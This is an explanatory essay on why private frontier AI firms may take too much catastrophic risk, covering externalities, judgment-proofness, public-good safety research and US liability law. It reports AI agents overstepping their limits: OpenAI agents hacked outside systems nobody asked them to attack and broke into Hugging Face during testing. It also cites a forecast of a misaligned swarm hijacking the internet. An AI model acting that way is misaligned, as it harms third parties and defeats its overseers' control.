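# Externalities and race incentives: the case against private firms as stewards of catastrophic AI risk

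## The case in outline

AI systems may soon be able to cause harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The technology's stewards are those who decide how to build these systems, how thoroughly to test them and when to release them. At the moment they are mostly a handful of private companies. These frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta, whose assistant runs inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They sell chatbots, coding tools and "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and several also charge other businesses for access to the underlying models. Most of the field is American. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China.

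A few jurisdictions have begun to turn safety practices into legal duties, though most risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (the five above and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Basu sets the accord beside two other stories that broke around the same time. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. And in a leaked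 prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Externalities, tail risk and care

Economists have a standard account of why a private steward might choose badly even with good information. Suppose a factory empties waste into a river upstream of a town. The town has to pay for water treatment and loses fishing, but the price of the factory's goods covers wages and materials but not these losses. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in the price. A tax on the waste, or a successful lawsuit by the town, would make the factory bear the cost, or "internalise" it.

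Now suppose the factory also stores waste behind a dam. In this invented example, the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would do $10 billion of damage, so the expected cost is $10 million a year. A risk like this, with a low probability and a very large loss, is called a tail risk. The owners could halve the chance of failure by spending $1 million a year to strengthen the dam. Economists use the term "care" for spending money or accepting delay to make an accident less likely or less severe. Here, care would reduce the expected damage by $5 million a year, so the townspeople and the factory's owners, taken together, should want it. But the factory is worth only $200 million, and its owners cannot lose more than that. Strengthening the dam would therefore reduce their own expected loss by only $100,000 a year, a tenth of what it would cost them.

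More generally, let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the total loss. Everyone together would minimise *x + p(x)L*, but a firm that bears only a share *s* of the loss minimises *x + p(x)sL*. The firm stops spending when one more dollar of care would cut its own expected loss by exactly a dollar, even though that dollar would cut the total expected loss by 1/*s* dollars. In the dam example *s* is 2%, so a firm that had optimised its safety budget would stop when another dollar of care would still cut the total expected loss by $50. This can happen even if the owners are neither callous nor wrong about the odds.

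Catastrophic risk is a chance of mass deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage, or human extinction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is the lower end of catastrophic harm. This is a forecast by one interested party, though one who sells the technology.

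*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the factory's logic to AI: firms capture the gains from frontier development, while the costs of catastrophic risk do not enter their decisions about what to release and how far to scale. The paper also likens these risks, in some narrow ways, to environmental ones, because the harm may be irreversible. But AI differs from the river case in who bears the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the textbook case, where a third party bears the whole cost, with a race to build advanced AI, where the danger falls on every competitor too. Unlike the factory's owners, AI executives are exposed to the danger they create, and any serious version of the argument has to explain why that isn't enough to make them careful. AI also has no measured failure rate equivalent to the 1 in 1,000, because it has not yet caused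 a catastrophe.

### The premises

The case against private firms as stewards runs as follows.

1. A firm bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe that it causes.
2. Liability law and insurance do not close the gap.
3. Competition penalises a firm that slows down alone.
4. Money, customers and staff flow towards less cautious firms, so control of the technology passes to them.
5. Reputation, founders' missions and employees' scruples are too weak to offset all this.

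Therefore, firms left to themselves will take too much catastrophic risk.

"Too much" here means more than people would accept if they counted every cost and benefit, wherever it fell. It does not mean more than zero. The argument can hold even if firms spend heavily on safety, as the dam's owners might already have done.

Each premise describes a different problem, so refuting one is not enough to defeat the case against the firms. A company with no rivals would still take too little care if it bore only a small share of the loss and neither courts nor insurers charged it for the rest. Racing requires competitors but may not require much of an externality, because each firm can fear the disaster and still prefer to be first if it expects the others to continue. Market selection does not require bad motives, because it works by determining which firms survive and grow.

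The fifth premise, that the pressures on firms outweigh the restraining influence of reputation, mission and staff, is the most open to challenge. The other four premises describe those pressures, but people sometimes resist pressure, so without the fifth the argument shows only that firms will be tempted. Showing that both sets of forces exist does not establish which is stronger.

Markets do reward some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which a provider sells access to an AI model and downstream firms bear costs when that model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the downstream firms generally raises that investment, contrary to the slogan that competition erodes safety. But the provider has this incentive because the harm falls on paying customers,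 and the paper's analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gives a bank's clients wrong answers, the bank loses money and can switch providers. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the provider, so they could not respond in this way.

### Who makes the case

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley make the case from experience. McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and both took part in the board's removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and they left the board. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article for The Economist, conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building effective regulation now. They argue that if any company could have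 governed itself, it was OpenAI, and that its attempt failed. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. When it needed capital, it created a for-profit subsidiary but left the non-profit in charge, with a board whose mandate was to uphold the mission.

The strength of this argument depends on whether OpenAI really was the best case. A defender of private firms could say that the structure was badly designed or that the board mishandled the dismissal, and neither fault would have much to do with profit. OpenAI's new directors, who commissioned an outside review of the episode, rejected the two former directors' account of events. One company's crisis, as told by two participants, is good evidence that a charitable board with formal control can lose, but much weaker evidence that every such board will.

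The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives a drier version of the argument under the heading of market failures. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. For example, non-consensual intimate imagery harms the victim, not the developer of the image tool. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and the report says it "remains uncertain" whether existing liability law can cope. The passage supports the first three premises, though it qualifies most of the important claims with "may", and it does not discuss market selection. The report recommends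 no policies. It is useful to the argument because a panel with nominees from over 30 countries reviewed the text, which makes it hard to dismiss as the view of one faction.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competing AI firms largely plan to deal with catastrophic risks when they arise, and that competition is driving a race to the bottom.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, addresses the fifth premise in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that this changes little while a "handful of unencumbered tech companies" race for market share and investors' cash. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf applies the same reasoning to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Supervisors work among bank staff only because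 the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without the state, he argues, evaluators would either draw industry-sized salaries from people invested in the company or earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn and eventually apply for jobs there. He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, as a precedent.

### Who answers it

Developers concede a surprising amount of the argument. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks more acute. His answer is to lead by example, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) admits that a company's example has the most influence when the company is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The essay also outlines legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing,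 embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself now looks too strong, but the proposals do not dispel his narrower suspicion that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic.

OpenAI also asked for federal rules in its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary of the same title, OpenAI's blueprint would write into federal law a set of recent and pending state measures, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. So at least on paper, two of the leading developers do not argue that they should be the sole stewards of catastrophic AI risk.

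The fuller defence of private governance comes from lawyers and policy scholars. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) want AI to be governed mainly by voluntary technical standards, written by committees of engineers, companies and civil society. They think such bodies know more than regulators, move faster and work across borders more easily. As a warning about governments, they cite the Clipper Chip, a US scheme to build police access into encrypted communications, which was abandoned within a few years after a researcher found serious flaws. They argue that markets are better at picking standards, and cite Wi-Fi's victory over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. But Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed, which its users could notice. A standard that lowers the odds of a catastrophe mainly protects people who aren't choosing between products,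 so market adoption is weak evidence that it works. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the standards aren't binding and that industry can capture the process.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps a larger role for the state. Government would authorise and oversee competing private bodies, and developers that chose to be certified by one would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball considers a central regulator a poor fit on practical and political grounds. Under the premises of the case against private firms, the lawsuit protection is risky because it removes some of the liability that might make a firm internalise harm and relies on the certifier's standard to replace it.

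Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, also want licensed private verifiers but are less hopeful about private governance alone. They describe how American railways agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signalling. That worked because a railway with an odd gauge mostly hurts itself, whereas an AI developer that skips three months of testing may gain from it. For that sort of problem, Hadfield and Freedman want mandatory baselines, so that a less careful rival cannot undercut a responsible firm.

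### What the conclusion leaves open

All five premises are about firms without outside constraint. Even if they are all true, it doesn't follow that a government ministry or an international agency would be a better steward, because the premises don't cover ministries or agencies. Mueller and Yoo draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it the "nirvana" fallacy to reject a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one that nobody can build. Following the legal scholar Neil Komesar, they argue that the question should instead be "who decides", with every candidate judged by how it actually behaves.

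Some of the premises apply almost unchanged to states. A national government answers to its own citizens, who would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Governments also compete. Bengio and colleagues observe that countries may hold back on safety measures if they think others are not adopting comparable ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models when profit-maximising firms would slow down voluntarily, notes that its results might also apply to the rivalry between the United States and China. And governments have failings that firms lack. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. International agreements require long negotiations and leave countries less room to experiment.

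A state can bind all the competitors in its territory at once, which no single firm can do. One speaker in a Canadian parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca calls self-regulation a good intermediate step because companies can put it in place quickly, but expects bad actors and some incentive to cut corners unless the same mandatory rules apply to everyone. Companies could still build AI models if this argument were accepted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance, which would change what carelessness costs them.

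## How much of a catastrophe falls on the firm that causes it

The dam's owners had little reason to strengthen it, because they could lose no more than their factory was worth. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this inability to pay changes a firm's choices. For example, suppose an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may spend too little on safety once the plant is running. It may also build a plant whose risks outweigh its benefits, because it would not have to pay for most of the possible damage.

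### The judgment-proof model

As before, *x* is care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *L* the total loss. Each further step of care lowers *p(x)* by less. Write *c(x)* for the cost of care and *W* for the firm's wealth, the most its owners can lose. Everyone together would minimise

*c(x) + p(x)L*.

Now suppose the law applies strict liability, a rule under which the firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. The firm then minimises

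*c(x) + p(x)·min(L, W)*,

where min(*L*, *W*) is the smaller of the loss and the firm's wealth. Shavell measures care directly in money, so there *c(x)* is simply *x*.

While the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and the firm chooses the efficient level of care. Once the loss *L* exceeds the firm's assets *W*, the firm stops adding care where *c′(x) = −p′(x)W*, short of the efficient level, where *c′(x) = −p′(x)L*. Beyond *W*, the size of the loss doesn't affect what the firm does, so a firm worth $1 trillion takes the same care against a loss of $2 trillion as against a loss of $20 trillion. Shavell also proves that a firm with small enough assets takes no care, and that above that point care rises with assets.

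Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its model could, in the worst case, cause a $20 trillion loss. A $5 billion precaution would cut the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. The expected saving to society is $20 billion (0.001 × $20 trillion), four times the cost. The owners' expected saving is at most $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion), so the firm declines. Only a firm worth more than $5 trillion would gain from buying this precaution.

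The gap is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose a court would treat the $5 billion precaution as the required standard. A developer that buys it escapes liability, whereas under strict liability the precaution would only lower its odds of having to pay. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, escaping liability is worth $10 billion to the owners, so they buy the precaution. If the chance is 0.3%, it is worth only $3 billion, so they don't. A negligence rule can therefore get a firm to take proper care even if it could never pay the full damages, provided that the danger is fairly likely and the court knows which precaution to require. The rule does much less to discourage the firm from building in the first place, since a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

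Limited wealth can also slightly strengthen a firm's incentive to take care. If a firm pays for care with money that victims would otherwise have collected after an accident, the victims in effect share the cost. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and adds that it matters less the rarer the accident. With a 1% risk, the discount on care is about 1%. The hypothetical developer counts only a twentieth of the harm, so a discount that small does little to offset the weak incentive.

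Polluting industries provide some evidence that firms behave this way. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon studied a 1996 US law that reduced lenders' exposure to the clean-up costs attached to their borrowers' collateral. Firms whose lenders had less at stake polluted more and cut their investment in pollution-control technology by 14.7%, while their production and employment changed little. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes Judson Boomhower's research on the judgment-proof problem among oil and gas companies, which Trout cites as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But pollution is common enough to measure, and many polluters are small compared with the damage they can do. Frontier developers may be different, because some are among the richest companies in the world.

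### Which developers could pay

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. That figure is roughly the most cover that commercial insurers would sell to one company, not an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid, but small developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI's position was less certain. Investors valued it at $300 billion, but by one report it had lost $5 billion in 2024, and it owned little that it could sell quickly. After such a judgment, its backers might have put in more money or abandoned it.

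Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion for the largest developers, and was surprised, having argued the opposite in earlier papers. Trout works for an insurer and had some reason to find more judgment-proofness, since the textbook case for compulsory insurance rests on it. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times against a major accident.

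That may well be right about a $20 billion judgment. But catastrophic harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a firm that could easily survive the smaller judgment might fall far short of being able to pay the larger one.

Developers' finances have also changed a great deal since mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter, and the leaked prospectus that Basu describes lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A $20 billion judgment would probably no longer bankrupt such a company. But Fortune also reports about $895 billion in future spending commitments, so if Anthropic failed, its suppliers would have large claims alongside the victims'. *Big Tech has now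 committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, though both could still borrow or sell assets to pay a judgment.

The owners of a company like Anthropic can now lose at most somewhere between several hundred billion dollars and $2 trillion, depending on what investors think the company is worth. For the giants, the limit is in the low trillions, going by the market values in Trout's article. For the smallest developers, it is probably still below $20 billion. A parent company can lower its limit by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes hold the parent responsible anyway.

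Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, 100,000 deaths would equal the entire value of a $1 trillion firm. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a loss of $13 trillion at the same price. Courts could award much less. The first premise looks strong for an engineered pandemic but weak for harms at the bottom of the catastrophic range, such as the network of hijacked machines that worries Amodei, because the richest developers could pay for most of that damage if the law made them.

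### The motive to stay in business

In the basic model, owners lose only the firm's current assets. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, economists whose work Trout summarises, point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. A company's market value already includes the profits investors expect, so the hypothetical developer's $1 trillion valuation is a fairly generous measure of what its owners could lose.

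A firm's wish to survive can lead it to take either more care or less. Suppose a start-up has $5 billion in assets and future profits that its owners value at $50 billion. If a $10 billion judgment would close the company, and it could not borrow against its prospects, the owners would lose $55 billion over an accident that did $10 billion of harm. They would take more care than the harm warrants. But a company can also fail because it runs out of money, and every dollar it spends on safety makes that slightly more likely. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that mainly faces this danger takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

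*Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) followed roughly 350 US firms that released pollutants into public waterways and eventually filed for bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they exceeded their pollution limits rose by 50%. After they filed, compliance returned to its level from well before bankruptcy. Filing doesn't make a firm richer, so the recovery fits an explanation based on the pressure to stay afloat better than one based on a shortage of assets. Closer monitoring by the court and creditors after filing could also have contributed.

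Trout expects the survival motive to make AI start-ups less careful, because their fear of falling behind would outweigh their fear of a rare accident. Anthropic is no longer really a start-up, but it may still be under much of the same pressure. Its $895 billion in commitments equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it probably has to keep growing quickly to meet them. Alphabet has a large advertising business to protect, and a disaster could threaten that business more than a slow year in AI would. If only money mattered, Alphabet should be the more careful of the two. This comparison is a guess about which danger each company fears more. Evans and Gilpatric's model is also less reliable for a firm betting on one big product, because it assumes that a firm's possible profits cluster around a single middle value. If a launch will either succeed or flop, profits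 cluster around two values, and the firm's care can then rise and fall irregularly as its assets grow.

### Safety research as a public good

Even firms rich enough to pay for every accident would still have a reason to underfund safety. Much of what makes AI safer is knowledge that rivals can use without paying for it. Suppose there are five developers, and a new method of controlling misbehaving models would cost $300 million to invent and cut each developer's expected liability by $100 million. The research is worth doing because it would save them $500 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $200 million.

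Competition makes this worse in a second way. Research is mostly a fixed cost that the firm pays before it sells anything. As Trout explains, when more companies share a market, each one sells less and so has fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

The two gaps multiply. The owners of the hypothetical $1 trillion developer count only a twentieth of the harm. If that developer pays for research that makes all five developers equally safer, it counts only a fifth of that twentieth, or 1% of the benefit. This assumes a catastrophe at any of the five would do the same damage.

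Some safety research escapes the problem because it also improves the product. Developers have put a lot of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more pleasant to use. The research most likely to be underfunded is exploratory work with uncertain results and nothing to sell, such as attempts to build systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, or much more. When the examples in the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted more priority overall, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that the neglect is worst for catastrophic risks. This is only modest evidence, because the survey records opinions and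 the difference comes from how the question was worded.

Firms invest heavily in capabilities research, even though it also leaks to rivals, because a new capability can win customers before others copy it. A method that prevents a rare disaster earns very little in that time.

### What lower risk is worth to everyone

None of this establishes how much society should spend. For that one needs an estimate of what the risk reduction is worth, and Jones, an economist at Stanford, has produced one for the extreme case of human extinction. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption now and spending that reduces a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

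*s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v*.

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should give up almost 2% of their income.

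The main calculation uses less cautious numbers. Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, and that no amount of money could remove half of it, while spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did too little to reduce it.

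These results depend on guesses about the risk and about how well money reduces it, and running the model 10 million times doesn't improve those guesses. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, the optimal spending is zero. Still, the calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it doesn't depend on unusual ethical views. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

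Jones's figure of 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, the economist said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). A $1 trillion firm facing a 1% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would make a one-time payment of at most that much to remove the danger completely. Ten such firms would pay at most $100 billion between them, about four months' worth of Jones's 1%. This calculation omits the fact that extinction would also kill the owners, which could considerably change how much they would pay. Governments can also fund research, so developers would not have to provide all of the missing money.

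### Benefits that developers do not collect

Benefits spill over as well as harms. If AI cures diseases or makes goods cheaper, most of the gain goes to people other than the developer. The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American business had captured about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations since the Second World War. They kept 7% in the first year, and then imitators and expiring patents reduced the extra profits by about 20% a year.

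A defender of the firms could argue that a company that ignores 95% of the harm but also misses out on 97.8% of the benefit might develop too little AI, and that ignoring some of the harm would partly correct this. Suppose a new model would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits and carries a 3% chance of a $20 trillion loss. The expected harm is $600 billion, so release is worthwhile. But the developer would collect only $22 billion of the benefit, and because it can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, its expected loss would be $30 billion. A profit-seeking firm would therefore withhold the model, which is more cautious than the public should want.

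So the judgment-proof model does not by itself prove that there will be too much AI. But the firm may still take too little care with the AI it builds. The $5 billion precaution from earlier would still save society as a whole $20 billion and the owners only $1 billion, whatever the developer's share of the benefits. An underpaid inventor may invent too little and also cut corners. A government worried about both problems could subsidise useful AI and charge separately for the danger.

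The defence is stronger when care takes the form of delay. If a developer holds a model back for three months of testing, the public loses three months of benefits, and the developer ignores most of that loss just as it ignores most of the harm. If it ignores about the same share of each, it might choose roughly the right delay. But competition upsets this balance, because when a rival would release a similar model in the meantime, the public loses little from the delay, while the developer could lose its customers.

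Nordhaus's 2.2% is also an average across the whole non-farm economy over half a century. Frontier developers might keep a larger share if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, or a smaller one if cheap imitations follow within months.

### Owners with other investments and customers with other worries

A pension fund that owns a piece of every large company has much more at stake than its shares in one developer. If a catastrophe wiped out a tenth of the stock market's value, the fund's shareholdings would lose about a tenth of theirs. The fund should favour the $5 billion precaution as long as at least a quarter of the $20 billion saving goes to companies in its portfolio. It should also favour shared safety research, because it owns part of the rivals that would benefit.

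A fund that owns the whole market would bear some of the losses an AI company caused other firms, which would be a powerful corrective if such funds ran AI companies. But at Alphabet and Meta, special classes of shares have long given the founders most of the votes, and a founder's fortune is usually concentrated in one company. Managers also often receive much of their pay in their company's stock. Even a fully diversified owner would count only part of the damage, because deaths and lost wages affect a portfolio only through profits. Such an owner would also share in the gains if AI made other companies more productive, so it might want AI developed as quickly as anyone else does.

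Customers are probably the stronger influence. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows why a provider invests in safety when its clients bear the cost of failures. Trout distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from accidents that hurt outsiders. Some product accidents could be very large. For example, a coding agent might put a bug into a widely used platform and shut down thousands of businesses. A company could attract customers by making its agents less likely to do that. Trout gives invented facts and false answers as a case where the market already works, because unreliable models are hard to sell to banks and the first firm to fix the problem would gain a large advantage.

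Some of this work should also reduce catastrophic risk. An agent that reliably does what its user asks and stops when told to is both a better product and a safer one. But customers would prefer to do without some precautions, such as a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and sometimes annoys a legitimate researcher. They would not notice if a firm skipped others, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Trout cites press reports that leading firms had rushed these tests or run them only after releasing the model. Those reports do not show how common the practice was, but a company that wanted to cut costs without upsetting its customers would start with tests like these.

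## How far liability law makes developers pay

The judgment-proof model assumes that a firm pays for any disaster it causes until its money runs out. Under American law it might pay much less, or nothing. This matters more now that the Trump administration is relying on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks expect existing liability law to work better than new regulation. Bessent has also refused to shield developers from lawsuits. He said in a television interview, described in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), that the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

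Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets people sue for an injury even if they have no contract with whoever caused it. State courts made most of it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort law applies unless a statute overrides it, so it covers AI by default.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose criminals trick a developer's model into writing an attack on software used by a hundred hospitals. Patients die when emergency rooms shut down, the hospitals' suppliers lose weeks of business, and millions of people have to rebook appointments. The usual claim against the developer would be negligence. Each victim would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

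The dead patients' families could probably show that the developer owed them a duty of care, because people generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure strangers physically. The suppliers probably could not, because courts mostly refuse to compensate strangers for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money that does not result from damage to the claimant's own body or property. Much of the harm from the network of hijacked machines that worries Amodei would be of this kind, so even a developer rich enough to pay for it might not be liable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, which would presumably cover an agent that emptied bank accounts.

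To prove breach, the families would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites a well-known but disputed test, under which a firm is negligent if the probability of harm times the loss exceeds the burden of preventing it (*P × L > B*). By this test, a developer that skipped the earlier $5 billion precaution, which saved society $20 billion, would be negligent. But the families would need evidence that the precaution cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody can yet measure. If no known technique would have prevented the misbehaviour, they would probably lose, because courts do not normally count not releasing the model as a reasonable precaution.

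A developer is easier to sue if it skips tests that its rivals run. Following industry practice is a defence, but not a complete one. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites tugboat operators, who had a duty to listen for storm warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever their industry's custom. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule to help victims further. Under it, a case could go to a jury without more evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect.

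*The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. The defence could fail because courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, and developers test their models for this sort of misuse. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who calls it "unsettled" whether developers or users are responsible.

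The attackers might also have used several models, or run a modified copy of a freely downloadable one on their own computers. The victims would struggle to show whose model was used. Even if they could, the developer might argue that a rival's model would have helped the attackers just as well.

Even when the law recognises a loss, developers may not have to pay for it if it is divided among many people. If ten million people each lost $50, the total would be $500 million, but few would sue individually over $50. Lawyers can combine such claims in a class action if a court finds them similar enough.

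If a victim had a 70% chance of getting past each of the four steps, the chance of getting past all four would be about 24%. The hypothetical $1 trillion developer, which already counted only a twentieth of a $20 trillion loss, would then count little more than 1% of it. The 70% figure is made up for illustration, and the families might have much better odds than that and the suppliers much worse.

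### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove breach. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* puts frontier AI development in this category. Training the most capable models is uncommon because only a few companies do it, although chatbots are widely used. A victim would still have to prove causation and a recognised kind of damage.

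Product liability, the law on defective products, is also strict, at least in name. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it drifted back towards negligence for design and warnings, so a plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Product liability also fits some AI accidents badly. In the incident that Bessent blamed on OpenAI's management, AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not sold those agents to anyone, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the gaps in product liability.

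Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets courts weigh the benefits that the developer does not collect. But it also requires victims to prove fault in a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

Under either rule, shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but owe nothing more. An investor with $10,000 of shares in the $1 trillion developer would lose $10,000 after a $20 trillion judgment. If shareholders had to cover the company's debts in proportion to their holdings, the same investor would owe $200,000. Legislatures could change the limited liability rule for AI companies, though investors might then demand much higher returns or decline to invest.

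### Charging for near-misses

No court can award damages after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter anyone from risking it. Liability also fails for disasters far smaller than extinction. In the Noema essay, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Liability can make firms more careful about such disasters only if courts apply it to smaller accidents beforehand.

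Courts add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to "pull forward" the expected cost of disasters too large to compensate. When a firm caused an accident it could pay for, the court would consider how much worse the same conduct could have turned out and charge the firm for that risk too.

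If an accident did $100 million of damage in circumstances that implied a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the firm would pay $100 million in compensation and another $1 billion in punitive damages ($10 trillion ÷ 10,000). A $10 trillion loss equals about a million deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use.

Let *q* be the probability that releasing a model leads to such a near-miss, *r* the chance that the same circumstances produce a catastrophe, and *L* the catastrophic loss. The expected catastrophic harm from the release is *qrL*. Charging the firm *rL* after every near-miss also costs it *qrL* in expectation, and the firm can afford each charge.

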